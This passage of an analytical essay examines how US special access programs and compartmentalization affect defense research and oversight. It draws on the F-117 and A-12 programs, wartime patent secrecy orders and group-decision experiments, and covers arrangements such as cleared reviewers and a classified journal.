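| Type of SAP | What outsiders may know | Who in Congress normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The program exists, but its details are secret | Members of the defense committees, and of the intelligence committees for intelligence programs |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing, including whether it exists | The same members |
| Waived | Nothing, including whether it exists | The chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager of each of those committees |

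The War Zone gives the B-21 bomber as an example of an acknowledged program. The RQ-170, a reconnaissance drone, was unacknowledged until the Air Force disclosed it. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the standard reports to Congress because those reports would harm national security. Its budget papers go only to the staff directors of the congressional committees.

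These limits affect technical oversight as well as politics. Members of Congress rely on staff to read cost reports and question engineers, but their personal staff cannot get access to any SAP. Contractors need the central office's approval to give SAP material to a member of Congress. An engineer who thinks her program is failing therefore has few people outside it to tell.

Restricting knowledge of a program to too few people can weaken oversight. In 1983, an audit found large financial discrepancies in Yellow Fruit, an unacknowledged Army program that provided security for missions in Central America. According to The War Zone, nobody had briefed the Army's most senior officers on the program, which operated from a commercial office a short drive from the Pentagon. The Army court-martialed several of the officers involved, and the department's training course still presents the affair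 as a reason for today's oversight rules.

### How SAPs differ from SCI

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) has its own chain of authority under the Director of National Intelligence, who also approves special access programs (SAPs) about intelligence sources and methods. The Pentagon's SAPs mostly protect weapons and military operations. Access to SCI does not grant access to a SAP, or vice versa. Someone with both has to report matters such as foreign contacts to two security offices.

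The SAP and SCI systems overlap in practice. Under agreed conditions, staff can discuss SAP material in a room built for SCI, and the Department of Defense requires its SAPs to share information with the intelligence agencies over approved networks. But each system has its own access lists, so a question that involves both may need two approvals.

### One engineer's way in and out

Suppose an engineer at an aircraft company is an expert on carbon-fiber panels, and a stealth program needs lighter ones. Even if the program badly needs her help, she normally cannot get access unless her company's contract lists the program in its security attachment.

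She also can't nominate herself, so someone already in the program has to know what she can do. She completes a questionnaire on matters such as foreign ties, unless she has completed one within the past year. If she answers "no" to every question, only the usual checks follow. If she answers "yes" to any, intelligence staff judge the risk, which takes more work even if the answer turns out to be harmless.

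She signs the agreement before the briefing, so she accepts permanent obligations before she knows what the secret is. She can be given random polygraph tests, and refusing one suspends her access immediately. Each year she must confirm or update her questionnaire. She must also report foreign travel in advance, normally 14 business days ahead for official trips.

The Department of Defense allows a company to use information from a special access program (SAP) in research the company funds itself only with written permission from the contracting agency and the program's government manager, plus a new set of security documents. If someone working on a SAP finds a way to cure aircraft panels that stops them from cracking, her company must meet these requirements before using the method in its own research on a different aircraft with the same problem. If another secret program also has cracked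 panels, she may never find out.

When her part of the work ends, a security officer debriefs her. She returns her documents, learns what she may put on a résumé, and gets a telephone number for later questions. As a contractor, she can keep her access in a new post only if she still works on the same contract. The company needs the agency's written agreement to keep the program's information after the contract ends. She will remember the curing method on her next project, but she cannot explain it to colleagues who lack access.

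### When collaboration counts as a need

The 2024 rules divide SAPs into two classes. Joint Force Integration SAPs protect information the department expects to share fairly widely among the services. Strategic Enabler SAPs protect information it wants to share less widely.

For a Joint Force Integration SAP, approving officials must consider whether a person could help collaboration and innovation across related programs. The engineer might therefore get into such a program because her curing method could be useful there, before she has a task that requires access. Oppenheimer used a similar test at Los Alamos, where a document only had to help someone work more effectively. For a Strategic Enabler SAP, officials may not consider a person's potential to help related programs at all.

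Access is also easier to transfer between Joint Force Integration SAPs. If the engineer is already in one, has a confirmed need-to-know for another of the same type and sensitivity, and has a recent questionnaire with no new problems, the second program cannot reject her as ineligible. Strategic Enabler SAPs do not accept another program's approval in this way.

These improvements help only after someone inside has thought of her. Their benefit also depends on how many programs fall into each class, which the public rules do not give. If the most advanced research is mostly in Strategic Enabler SAPs, the people with the most to learn from each other will still need the stricter approval.

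A new security manual followed in January 2025. That July, the Department of the Air Force's *Security Enterprise Governance* (2025) put the 2024 policy into effect for the department's staff. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of an AI system for classification decisions. He complained in his memo that existing procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

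The Pentagon plans to start the trial on a small scale within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which trained officials now make and record in hundreds of separate places. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over-classification and under-classification. He also warned that it could make mistakes faster, and that an adversary could combine many releases that are harmless on their own.

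The trial concerns how officials classify information, which is only part of the engineer's problem. Even if officials labeled the report she wants more accurately, she would still not be on the program's access list.

### The F-117 and the Skunk Works

Lockheed's best-known secret aircraft came from a small development division in Burbank, California, nicknamed the Skunk Works. The engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson started it in 1943 to build the XP-80, a prototype jet fighter, which his team finished in 143 days. In the 1950s the division flew the U-2 spy plane about eight months after getting approval to build it.

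Johnson kept outsiders away and limited the number of people on each project, but wanted very little separation among those inside. Designers worked close to the workshop, so a mechanic could ask the person who had made a drawing about it. Johnson also wanted daily contact with the customer and as few written reports as possible. Du Pont's question-and-answer routine with the Chicago laboratory would have been hard to maintain there, because designers and mechanics shared a building.

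The division used the same approach for stealth. By the mid-1970s a Lockheed radar specialist, Denys Overholser, had found a way to predict how radar would bounce off an aircraft made of flat panels. He worked with the people who had to make such an aircraft fly. Their first test aircraft flew in December 1977, about twenty months after Lockheed won the contract. The Air Force ordered the F-117 in November 1978, and the plane first flew in June 1981.

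The F-117 stealth fighter's first squadron was ready in 1983, but the Air Force did not admit that the aircraft existed until November 1988. Until then it kept the F-117s at a remote airfield in Nevada and flew them only at night. When one crashed in California in 1986, troops sealed off the site. Journalists had guessed that a stealth fighter existed, and a toy company sold a model of it that year, but the model had the wrong name and shape.

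Ten years of official secrecy is twice the average that the 1970 task force expected for tightly controlled information. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown had announced in August 1980 that the United States could build aircraft that were very hard to detect by radar. The design, materials and number of aircraft stayed secret. This is roughly the division between public and secret information that the task force had recommended.

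The principle behind Overholser's method came from work that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in Moscow in 1962 and that the US Air Force later translated. His paper helped American designers because Soviet officials had let him publish it. It shows how open publication can help research, and also why officials worry about it, since the benefit went to a rival.

Secrecy also caused problems for the F-117. Its pilots worked nights during the week and returned to a daytime schedule at weekends, which left them exhausted. Two died in night crashes, in 1986 and 1987, though night flying in low visibility is dangerous for rested pilots too. Few commanders could include the aircraft in their plans, and it first saw combat in Panama in December 1989, a year after the Air Force disclosed it. To try to prevent such delays, the Department of Defense now requires a program to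 tell military planners about a secret capability once the program expects it to have an operational effect within 36 months.

It is hard to say how much of the Skunk Works' speed came from secrecy, because Johnson also chose very good engineers, had unusual freedom from his managers and customers, and often used parts from other aircraft. The F-117, for example, used the same type of engine as a Navy fighter. The division's closed teams also had failures, such as the D-21 spy drone, which flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971 and never brought back a usable photograph. The successes show that a closed team can work quickly, but not that an open team with the same people would have been slower.

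A closed team also could not protect itself completely from its own members. In 1984 an engineer at Northrop, which was working on a stealth bomber, tried to sell secrets to FBI agents he believed were working for the Soviet Union.

### Bad news on the A-12

In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers. The contract set a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion and required the companies to pay anything above it. The aircraft soon became several thousand pounds too heavy, and the companies had trouble making its large composite parts.

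In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was going well. Five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling and that the first flight would be more than a year late.

In an internal inquiry completed that November, Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, found that people inside the program had seen warning signs for months. The Navy's managers had relied on the optimistic end of the cost forecasts, and a Pentagon analyst's estimate of a far larger overrun did not reach Cheney. Beach blamed a culture that encouraged officials to be optimistic and protect their programs, and he doubted the problem was limited to the Navy.

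The analyst understood the figures, and both she and her superiors were allowed to see them, so compartmentalization does not explain why her warning went no further. Overruns are hidden in unclassified weapons programs too. But secrecy probably removed some later chances to catch the problem, since few independent cost experts or congressional staff could examine the program. Someone outside the chain of command might have asked why the official forecast was so much lower than the analyst's.

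Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991. The Navy said the companies had defaulted on the contract and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. They sued, arguing among other things that the government had failed to share its "superior knowledge". The legal doctrine of that name may require an agency to disclose vital information that a contractor lacks and cannot get elsewhere. The companies said the government knew from the F-117 and the B-2 bomber how difficult and heavy stealth structures could be.

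To test this claim, a court would have had to examine those two aircraft in detail. The Air Force objected that this would reveal state secrets, and the trial judge ended that part of the case. Lower courts then disagreed for years about who owed money to whom.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. The companies had a plausible defense, but no court could hear it in full without exposing secrets. The government therefore could not recover its $1.35 billion in court, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they wanted. In 2014 the companies settled by agreeing to provide aircraft and ship work worth about $400 million.

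The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government had withheld crucial knowledge, whether that knowledge would have saved the A-12, or whether the government had any duty to share such secrets. Secrecy therefore prevented a public answer to whether it had caused the program to fail.

Outside evidence gives the companies' account some support. Northrop, which was building the B-2, led the rival team for the A-12, and that team refused to make a final offer at a fixed price. Northrop's engineers may have known from experience how hard the work would be. But the team may also have refused simply because it disliked the financial risk, and General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had accepted that risk knowing they had less experience with stealth.

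### Complaints from officials

In 2023 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group near Washington, published a study of government secrecy. The study said SAPs were harming national security, inflating budgets and "reducing our innovative edge", Fox News reported. In one example, military offices were developing duplicate programs without communicating with each other. In another, battlefield units used commercial satellite images because they could not get better ones out of a SAP.

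Duplication is the most relevant complaint here because it is the harm compartments could most easily cause unnoticed. But while the programs remain secret, outsiders cannot check how much money it wasted. Some duplication is also deliberate. The Manhattan Project, for example, funded several methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work.

Fox News says the center based its study on interviews with current and former officials, while Stars and Stripes describes a dozen working group sessions with officials and outside experts. Either way, the participants were not a random sample, and people with complaints about secrecy had more reason to take part. Their accounts are credible evidence that specific incidents happened, but weaker evidence of how common those incidents were.

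Several of the study's other examples concern problems with ordinary classification, which removing every SAP would not fix. General John Raymond, the former head of the Space Force, could not publicly name satellites that newspapers wrote about regularly. The study counted more than 2,000 classification guides and about 1,400 officials with the power to classify information. It argued that nobody can master so many rules, so staff classify by habit because "it's safe, it's easy and it takes little or no thought".

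Space programs had produced similar complaints for years. In March 2020 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that classified work made up about $3.6 billion, or 35%, of the Space Force's $10.3 billion request for research and development. An executive at the satellite company Inmarsat said that companies' investment in new technology would depend heavily on what officials could discuss with them. The Air Force's chief of staff expected classification to make it harder to persuade Congress to fund some programs.

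The Pentagon replaced its classification policy for secret space programs around the beginning of 2024. John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space policy, said the old document had roots going back 20 years and didn't suit current conditions. According to ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD’s Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*, he thought moving information from a special access program to ordinary Top Secret would bring "massive value to the warfighter". He also hoped it would eventually allow more sharing with allies.

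Such a change removes the access list, but the information stays classified. The person holding a report could then normally decide whether an engineer with a Top Secret clearance needs it, as with any other classified document.

In Breaking Defense's *DoD completely rewrites classification policy for secret space programs* (2024), Plumb said he was concerned about secrecy that "hampers our ability to get work done", and that making information unclassified was not his priority. The new policy did not declassify plans for fighting in space. Plumb also said that a special access program must have technical features that justify the restriction, which should make it harder to create one out of habit.

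His statements describe the reform's aims, not its results. Feinberg's October 2026 complaint about stovepipes suggests that the wider problem persisted, although his memo covered the whole department and was meant to justify a new system.

### Boundaries around a problem and boundaries through it

The F-117 and A-12 programs both restricted access to protect stealth technology, but they set the limits in different places. Access limits can include everyone whose knowledge is needed to solve a problem, or they can shut out some of those people or withhold some of the facts they need.

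| Project | Knowledge inside the boundary | Useful knowledge outside it |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 | Radar theory, design, testing and construction | Needs of military planners |
| Wartime Los Alamos | Physics, chemistry and bomb design | Production schedules at other sites |
| Y-12 at Oak Ridge | Chemistry and plant operation | Behavior of neutrons in water |
| A-12 | Design and construction by two companies | By the companies' account, lessons from the F-117 and B-2 |

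The F-117's engineers could solve their main problem together, and most of the aircraft's difficulties arose when pilots and planners had to use it. Los Alamos scientists could also work together on their design problem, but Manley's questions about deliveries involved work outside the laboratory. At Y-12, compartmentalization kept the chemists from learning the one fact they needed to work safely.

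The same access boundary can include everyone needed to solve one problem but exclude people needed to solve another. A manager who checks only whether the design team is complete may overlook the planners who will use the aircraft or the neighboring plant that will store the material.

Managers also have to guess, before the work starts, who a program will need. Suppose a design needs five specialists, and managers have an independent 90% chance of including each one. The probability that they include all five is about 59%. For ten specialists, it is about 35%. Even careful managers will often leave someone out, so it matters how quickly a team can notice the gap and admit the missing person.

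When one compartment covers a whole problem, each person inside it knows more and so can reveal more. Dividing the problem among several compartments limits what any one person can reveal but, like Groves's rule, suits factory work better than laboratory research.

The A-12 fits this distinction only partly. If the companies were right, wider access would have given their engineers the lessons of two earlier aircraft. It would not have gotten the analyst's estimate to Cheney, because everyone who stopped the estimate already had access.

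## What do systematic studies say about secrecy and research?

Studies of secret patents have found that hiding an invention reduces later work by people who could have built on it. Research on groups is more mixed, because people who talk less with each other sometimes find better answers to hard problems. Hardly any of this research tests need-to-know itself, but it includes comparisons, which the historical cases mostly lack. For example, Feynman's computing group sped up after his lecture, but there was no second IBM group that went without the lecture to compare it with.

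### Wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defense. Patent examiners sent applications with a possible military use to reviewers from four wartime agencies. If any reviewer asked for secrecy, the office stopped work on the application and ordered the inventor not to disclose the invention. Inventors could not appeal the order and faced up to two years in prison for violating it.

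The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the applications that received orders in government archives and studied the 6,353 that had become patents by 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents because officials kept them secret after the war.

Officials picked out important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these about one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. If Gross had simply compared secret patents with public ones, secrecy would have seemed to make inventions more influential.

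The sudden end of the program gave Gross a better comparison. On 30 November 1945 the patent office lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders, regardless of when the inventors had applied. Secrecy had delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average, but had hardly delayed those filed in 1945. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and measured how the gap between them changed from early to late filings. If officials chose equally important inventions throughout the war, that change reflects how long the secrecy lasted. He found no sign that officials had become more selective.

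He traced later work through citations. Among inventors and firms with no wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents to receive any citation by 1979. Secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely. The 12.9-point difference is about 15% of the usual rate, since 86% of these patents received at least one citation. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later. The next generation of improvements was smaller, but other inventors did not forget the hidden inventions for good.

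Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. The table compares patent owners whose wartime applications in a field were all secret with owners who had almost no secret applications in that field. It gives the estimated difference in their chance of filing any patent in the field after the war.

| Period | Owners without a wartime research contract | Owners with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | −40 points | +12 points |
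| 1951–1955 | −38 points | +9 points |
| 1956–1960 | −26 points | +3 points |

The estimated effect on contractors is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect on other owners was large and lasted at least ten years after the orders ended. Small owners were the most likely to leave a field. They may have had fewer other projects to support them while they waited, and by 1945 they had moved into other work.

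To test whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogs of du Pont, which had more secrecy orders than any other chemical manufacturer. He looked for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from non-secret patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The search covered only one company, and another firm may have been selling something that did the same job.

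The orders seem to have kept inventions out of print. Gross took 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, and counted how often they appeared in the text of other patents and in books that Google had scanned. Stems from secret patents became much more common from 1945, when officials lifted the orders, but not before. Wartime classification was hiding some of the same technology, so the orders were not the only cause. The test also can't detect spying, because a foreign government that stole an invention would not have published it in an American book.

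Patents are an imperfect record of research. The Patent Office did not print citations until February 1947, so Gross missed the earliest follow-on work, though a separate test using new words in patent titles gave similar results. Firms that stopped patenting might also have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross doubts this, because he would then expect large firms to have reacted most. He could measure only part of the cost that the 1970 task force wanted officials to weigh, and the total cost to American research is unknown. The overall loss may have been limited, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

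### The contractors' exception

Gross's results for contractors are the closest to a test of compartmentalization. Firms that did research for the wartime government could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable people who needed it for development or manufacture, so an invention kept secret from the public could still reach some of the people able to use it.

Longer secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to the contractors' patents. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a loss as large as other inventors suffered. This fits the idea that sharing a secret within a limited group avoids much of the damage.

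But contractors, unlike other inventors, had the government as a customer, so they had a reason to keep working on an invention they could not sell to anyone else. After the war, military money may also have drawn other firms back to the contractors' fields. Gross did not measure how often contractors asked to share an invention, or who received it.

### Secrecy orders since the war

The Patent Office can still issue secrecy orders, now under a 1951 law that requires officials to renew them every year. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000 to learn what happened while an invention was secret and nobody could cite it.

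They solved this problem by counting citations to the earlier patents that the inventions built on. Suppose two antenna patents from the same year have attracted the same number of citations. Inventors then improve on each, and officials make one improvement secret while the other becomes public. If publishing an improvement leads to further work, the patent behind the public improvement should attract more citations from then on than the patent behind the secret one.

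The main sample had 505 patents that a secret invention had built on and 1,244 matched patents that a public invention had built on. All the secrecy orders lasted more than three years. While they were in force, the patents behind secret inventions received an average of 2.3 citations, compared with 3.7 for the matched patents. After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated a 41% reduction in citations, though another statistical model gave 29%. The gap had not closed five years after the secret inventions became public.

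Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect. The Patent Office did not publish an application until it granted a patent, which usually took about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. The short orders are a useful check because they should also have shown a gap if secret inventions simply tended to build on dead ends.

The loss again seems to have been smaller among organizations close to military work. Citations from defense contractors fell by about 27% of their average, and citations from everyone else by about 72%. The study uses this comparison to show that the decline did not come only from defense firms hiding their own inventions. The gap may also mean that contractors heard about some of the secret work through other channels, but nobody tested that.

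A change in the law allowed a test of the effects of less secrecy. From late 2000, the Patent Office published most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it granted them. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* reports that patenting and research spending rose after the change, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed early publication on the grounds that it would discourage inventors. But these inventors could still get a patent, which protected them legally against copying, while a weapons laboratory has no such protection against a foreign rival.

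Secrecy can also deprive the original discoverer of benefits. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examines what companies gain when outside scientists build on research the companies have published. When the amount of outside work doubled, the chance that the company's researchers published again rose from about 50% to 59%. The chance that the company filed a related patent five or more years later rose from about 30% to 37%, and its researchers were more likely to stay. Companies choose what to publish, so these gains might not extend to the results they most want to keep secret.

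All these studies compare secrecy with publication. A government that has already decided to keep a project secret faces a different choice, between one large group of insiders and several small ones.

### Hands-on skill in secret weapons programs

In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the secret biological weapons programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, using documents and interviews with former participants. She concluded that all of them achieved less than their resources would suggest, largely because they were bad at creating and passing on practical skill.

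Researchers call this tacit knowledge, know-how that people do not or cannot write down. A colleague could put some of it into words, but only while working beside someone and seeing what that person does wrong. Other skills take a long time working together to pass on. An American nuclear program had this problem in the early 2000s, when it struggled to remake a foam used on missile warheads after specialists had retired. Compartmentalization can prevent the same contact between people who are all still employed. Szilard made a similar point when he said that du Pont could not receive knowledge in a package.

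According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Soviet officials avoided direct links between parts of their program so that each person would know less about the whole. As a result, teams repeatedly had trouble taking over work from one another. Long distances between sites made contact even harder. Managers also punished failure, and staff sometimes falsified results to protect themselves.

The American program gave its scientists more freedom and was not hiding a treaty violation, but its results were also disappointing. It suffered from divided management, repeated reorganizations and low priority. Poor coordination can therefore hold a program back even without extreme secrecy.

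Reviewers admired the book's evidence but questioned how much the comparison could prove. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, reviewing it alongside Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, complained that it never defined success precisely, and noted that the South African program had arguably done the job its government gave it. He also suggested that the fragmentation of the Soviet program might have helped its scientists by making it harder for Soviet leaders to interfere with all of them, whereas scientists in Iraq's smaller program could not escape their rulers' interference.

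Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wanted a table that set out every case against every factor. Even that would not separate the causes, because the book has only five cases and its framework has eight factors. Three are inside a program, such as management style, and five are outside it, such as foreign help. If each could only be good or bad, there would be 256 possible combinations. The interviews make it believable that secrecy obstructed the work, but not that it mattered more than fear, poor management or lack of political support.

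### Facts spread across a group

Psychologists can test the effects of divided knowledge more directly by deciding which facts each person receives. In a "hidden profile" experiment, the group has enough information to find the best choice, but each member's share makes a worse one look better. *Process gains in group decision making* describes these as tasks on which a group could outperform individuals.

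Suppose three reviewers must choose between two alloys. Alloy A has three advantages, and every reviewer has read about all three. Alloy B has six, but each reviewer has read about a different two. If they vote without talking, they will all choose A, because each knows of three advantages for A and only two for B. If one reviewer mentions the two she knows for B, the other two will each count four for B and change their minds.

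In most of these experiments, members can say anything they like, but they still often choose badly. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the unshared facts, but people mostly talked about what everyone already knew. *Quality of group decisions by board members* adds that groups tend to stay with the option most members preferred before the discussion.

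Opening a compartment would therefore not be enough to make people use each other's knowledge. The three reviewers would need a reason to mention their facts about alloy B, but each already thinks the decision is obvious. A rule against mentioning those facts makes the mistake nearly certain. It also makes the mistake harder to notice, because a manager who receives the same recommendation from three separate reviewers will probably take their agreement as strong evidence.

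The experiments exaggerate the danger in one way, since researchers deliberately arrange the facts to mislead participants. In a real project, each person's share of the information may point to the right choice. But the experiments also understate the danger, because participants know they are solving one problem together, while people in separate compartments may not know that the other group, or the decision, exists.

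### When less contact helps

*The network structure of exploration and exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) gives a reason to think that some missing conversations are useful, unlike those described so far, which were harmful or at best harmless. It describes a computer simulation in which many problem solvers looked for a good solution. Each could try small changes of its own or copy a more successful neighbor.

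The value of each choice in the problem depended on the others, so a solution could be better than anything close to it and still be far from the best. In a network where news traveled quickly, everyone soon copied the best solution so far and stopped searching. In a slower network, average results were worse at first, but separate groups held on to different ideas for longer and eventually found better solutions.

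In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran data science competitions in which they randomly assigned participants to communication networks. In some teams, everyone could see everyone else's solutions, while in others of the same size, information had to travel through more people. The teams in which information spread more slowly consistently found better solutions.

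In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) arranged people in 16-person networks and varied how tightly the members were clustered. People in tight clusters collected more varied information but came up with fewer different explanations for it. A project might therefore want its members to share measurements early and interpretations later.

How often people have contact matters too. In other experiments, members of some groups saw each other's answers all the time, some never did, and some did only occasionally. Constant contact raised the average quality of the answers but lowered the quality of the best one, because people stopped looking for new ideas. Occasional contact gave most of the improvement in the average without lowering the quality of the best answer.

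More recent work has narrowed the conditions under which isolation helps. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds collaboration to the usual models, so its simulated problem solvers can either copy a finished answer or combine their perspectives to find one that neither would have found alone. Sparse networks do better when the solvers mostly copy, while highly connected networks do better when they mostly collaborate. Groups in a dense network can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity* also treats the best network as dependent on how people learn and how hard the problem is.

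This helps explain why Los Alamos gained from discussion even though its problems were complex. Segrè, for example, combined his measurement with the bomb designers' plan rather than copying a better answer from them.

The advantage of sparse contact may be small. In experiments with multidisciplinary teams, dense networks slightly hurt people looking for new ideas and moderately helped those refining existing ones. Teams did better across 34 tasks when their communication did not run through one central person. Groves's rule that unexpected questions needed special permission created this kind of bottleneck.

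### Separate attempts and separate parts

A slow network differs from a set of compartments. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, the groups were loosely connected rather than sealed off, so a good solution could eventually reach everyone. Everyone was also working on the same problem and could recognize a better answer, which the Y-12 chemists could not have done.

The experiments support compartments best when several groups work separately on the same problem. If each of three teams has an independent 30% chance of finding a workable design, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. If the teams talk early and all adopt the same approach, that chance may fall to 30%. Bush gained a similar benefit from independent work in 1941, when American scientists assessed the bomb without seeing the British report.

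If the three teams hold different parts of one design, keeping them apart does not produce more attempts, because the project needs all the parts to work and to fit together. This is closer to the hidden profile experiments, in which the group fails because nobody combines what its members know. Managers who divide a project to hide its purpose usually create this situation.

Compartmentalization can both protect alternative lines of research and keep them from being compared. The Navy's isolation allowed Abelson's work on thermal diffusion to continue while the Army favored other methods. But separate attempts are useful only if someone eventually compares them, and for more than a year nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to do so did.

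## How can closed groups still check and help one another?

Managers can give a few people access to several compartments, or circulate selected results among readers with clearances. Some people then learn more than their own task requires, so the project loses some of the protection that compartments provide. Most of these arrangements have been small and have caused no publicly known disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies began sharing information much more widely. This made a huge leak possible in 2010, and the agencies partly reversed the change.

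### One reviewer or fifteen liaisons

The six groups of ten in the imaginary project form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. To connect every pair, managers could pick fifteen liaisons and read each one in to one extra group. Or they could read one outside reviewer in to all six groups, which takes six read-ins instead of fifteen. But she could then expose the secrets of all six groups, while a liaison could expose those of only two.

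| Arrangement | Links | Pairs of groups that someone can compare | Most that one insider can expose | Average exposure per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer in all six groups | 6 | 15 | 100% | 18% |
| Two reviewers in three groups each | 6 | 6 | 50% | 18% |
| Six reviewers in three groups each | 18 | 15 | 50% | 20% |
| Fifteen liaisons in two groups each | 15 | 15 | 33% | 21% |

The averages hardly differ, so the choice between one reviewer and fifteen liaisons depends mostly on how much managers fear the worst case. Investigators can examine one reviewer far more thoroughly, but a foreign spy service then has to recruit only one person.

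The single reviewer may help less than the table suggests. She has less than a day a week for each group. When managers grouped people by their work, they still separated five useful pairs. If she recognizes half of those connections, the project recovers two or three.

She may also have to give a rule without explaining it, when the reason for it belongs to another compartment. Feynman objected to doing this at Oak Ridge.

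### Groves's advisers

Compton worried that poor exchange between scientists was delaying bomb design, and in December 1942 he suggested to the civilian committee on uranium research that more "responsible persons" should be "free of compartmentalization", according to the National Counterintelligence Center. The agreement he reached with Groves and Oppenheimer six months later was much narrower.

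Groves relied on a few advisers instead. Conant and Tolman officially became his advisers on 25 February 1943, though he had consulted both since the previous year, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*. They replaced the committee's leaders as his main contacts with the civilian research office. Those leaders included Compton, Urey and Ernest Lawrence, who each ran a competing research program. The change left fewer people advising Groves on the project as a whole, but Conant and Tolman had no method of their own to promote.

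Tolman was also the main liaison between the National Defense Research Committee and Los Alamos, and he lectured at the laboratory's opening conference in April 1943. That August he became scientific adviser to the American members of the committee that coordinated the work with Britain and Canada (*The Manhattan Project*). He could therefore compare what several sites and governments were doing.

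His advice had mixed results. The Nuclear Museum says his opinion carried serious weight with Groves, but the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos took effect despite his warning that they might be too strict. He had more success a year later as one of three reviewers of Abelson's thermal diffusion plant, though Oppenheimer had already pointed out its potential use.

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft rules for declassifying the project's research, a job that required broad access. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer, Urey and Lawrence, sorted the project's subjects into three categories. The members doubted that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security for long, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. But their guidelines let officials release information only if it would advance science or technology, or if outsiders already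 knew it or could easily get it. Officials could release nothing that endangered military security.

### A journal for people with clearances

The *Journal of Defense Research*, a classified quarterly that began in 1969, sent secret papers to people who might not have known to ask for them. Expert referees reviewed each paper first, as they would for an ordinary scientific journal.

The journal applied the need-to-know test to each paper instead of each reader. Before publication, the government official responsible for the research contract had to clear the article, knowing how widely it would circulate. Every article was Confidential or Secret, so the journal could not help people whose work was Top Secret or in special access programs. In 1985 it distributed about 1,200 copies, 60% to defense contractors and 34% to the Department of Defense.

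A Pentagon board that reviewed periodicals voted unanimously in 1984 that the journal was a significant security risk. It argued that each reader worked in a single discipline and did not need papers from so many others. It also thought the journal cost too much and duplicated the department's database of technical reports. A security director had complained that the journal's distribution violated the "spirit" of need-to-know.

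The deputy secretary of defense tentatively agreed to close the journal, but its publisher, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, appealed. A panel of the Defense Science Board (1985) then met for one day and recommended keeping it. The panel pointed out that people working on lasers were physicists and engineers who were currently applying their skills to lasers, and that they needed to communicate with other fields. On duplication, an official from the database said its reports held detailed results, while journal articles gave an overview that often drew on several reports.

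The security director also withdrew most of his objection. He said the regulations required need-to-know only as far as operational needs allowed, and that the journal's survival should not depend on that rule. The deputy secretary decided in May 1985 to keep the journal.

The referees seem to have reviewed the papers seriously. They rejected 32%, accepted 20% unchanged and asked for changes to the other 48%, so about 70% of the published articles had changed after review. Some of those changes may have been stylistic. By contrast, an ordinary classified report may never reach a critic outside the office that paid for it.

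The evidence on security is weaker. The panel knew of no violations involving the journal, but violations can go undetected, as spying at Los Alamos did during the Manhattan Project. The panel also said that summary articles saved "incalculable time and effort", but gave no example of a project that an article had rescued. Its members were defense scientists and engineers, many of them familiar with the journal, though none had a direct part in running it.

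The panel recommended dropping the unclassified abstracts because it thought they served little purpose and were not worth the risk. It did not discuss that an abstract anyone may read is one of the few ways for people outside the group to find out that there is something to ask for.

Papers for classified technical meetings were also cleared for a known audience. Listeners could ask questions, as they had at the Los Alamos colloquium, so a speaker could learn that someone in another field had already solved her problem.

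### Outside experts with clearances

JASON, a group of academic scientists founded in 1960, has provided a more independent check. Its members, usually a few dozen, have clearances and choose their own successors. They work together for several weeks each summer on questions from government agencies, and then most return to their universities.

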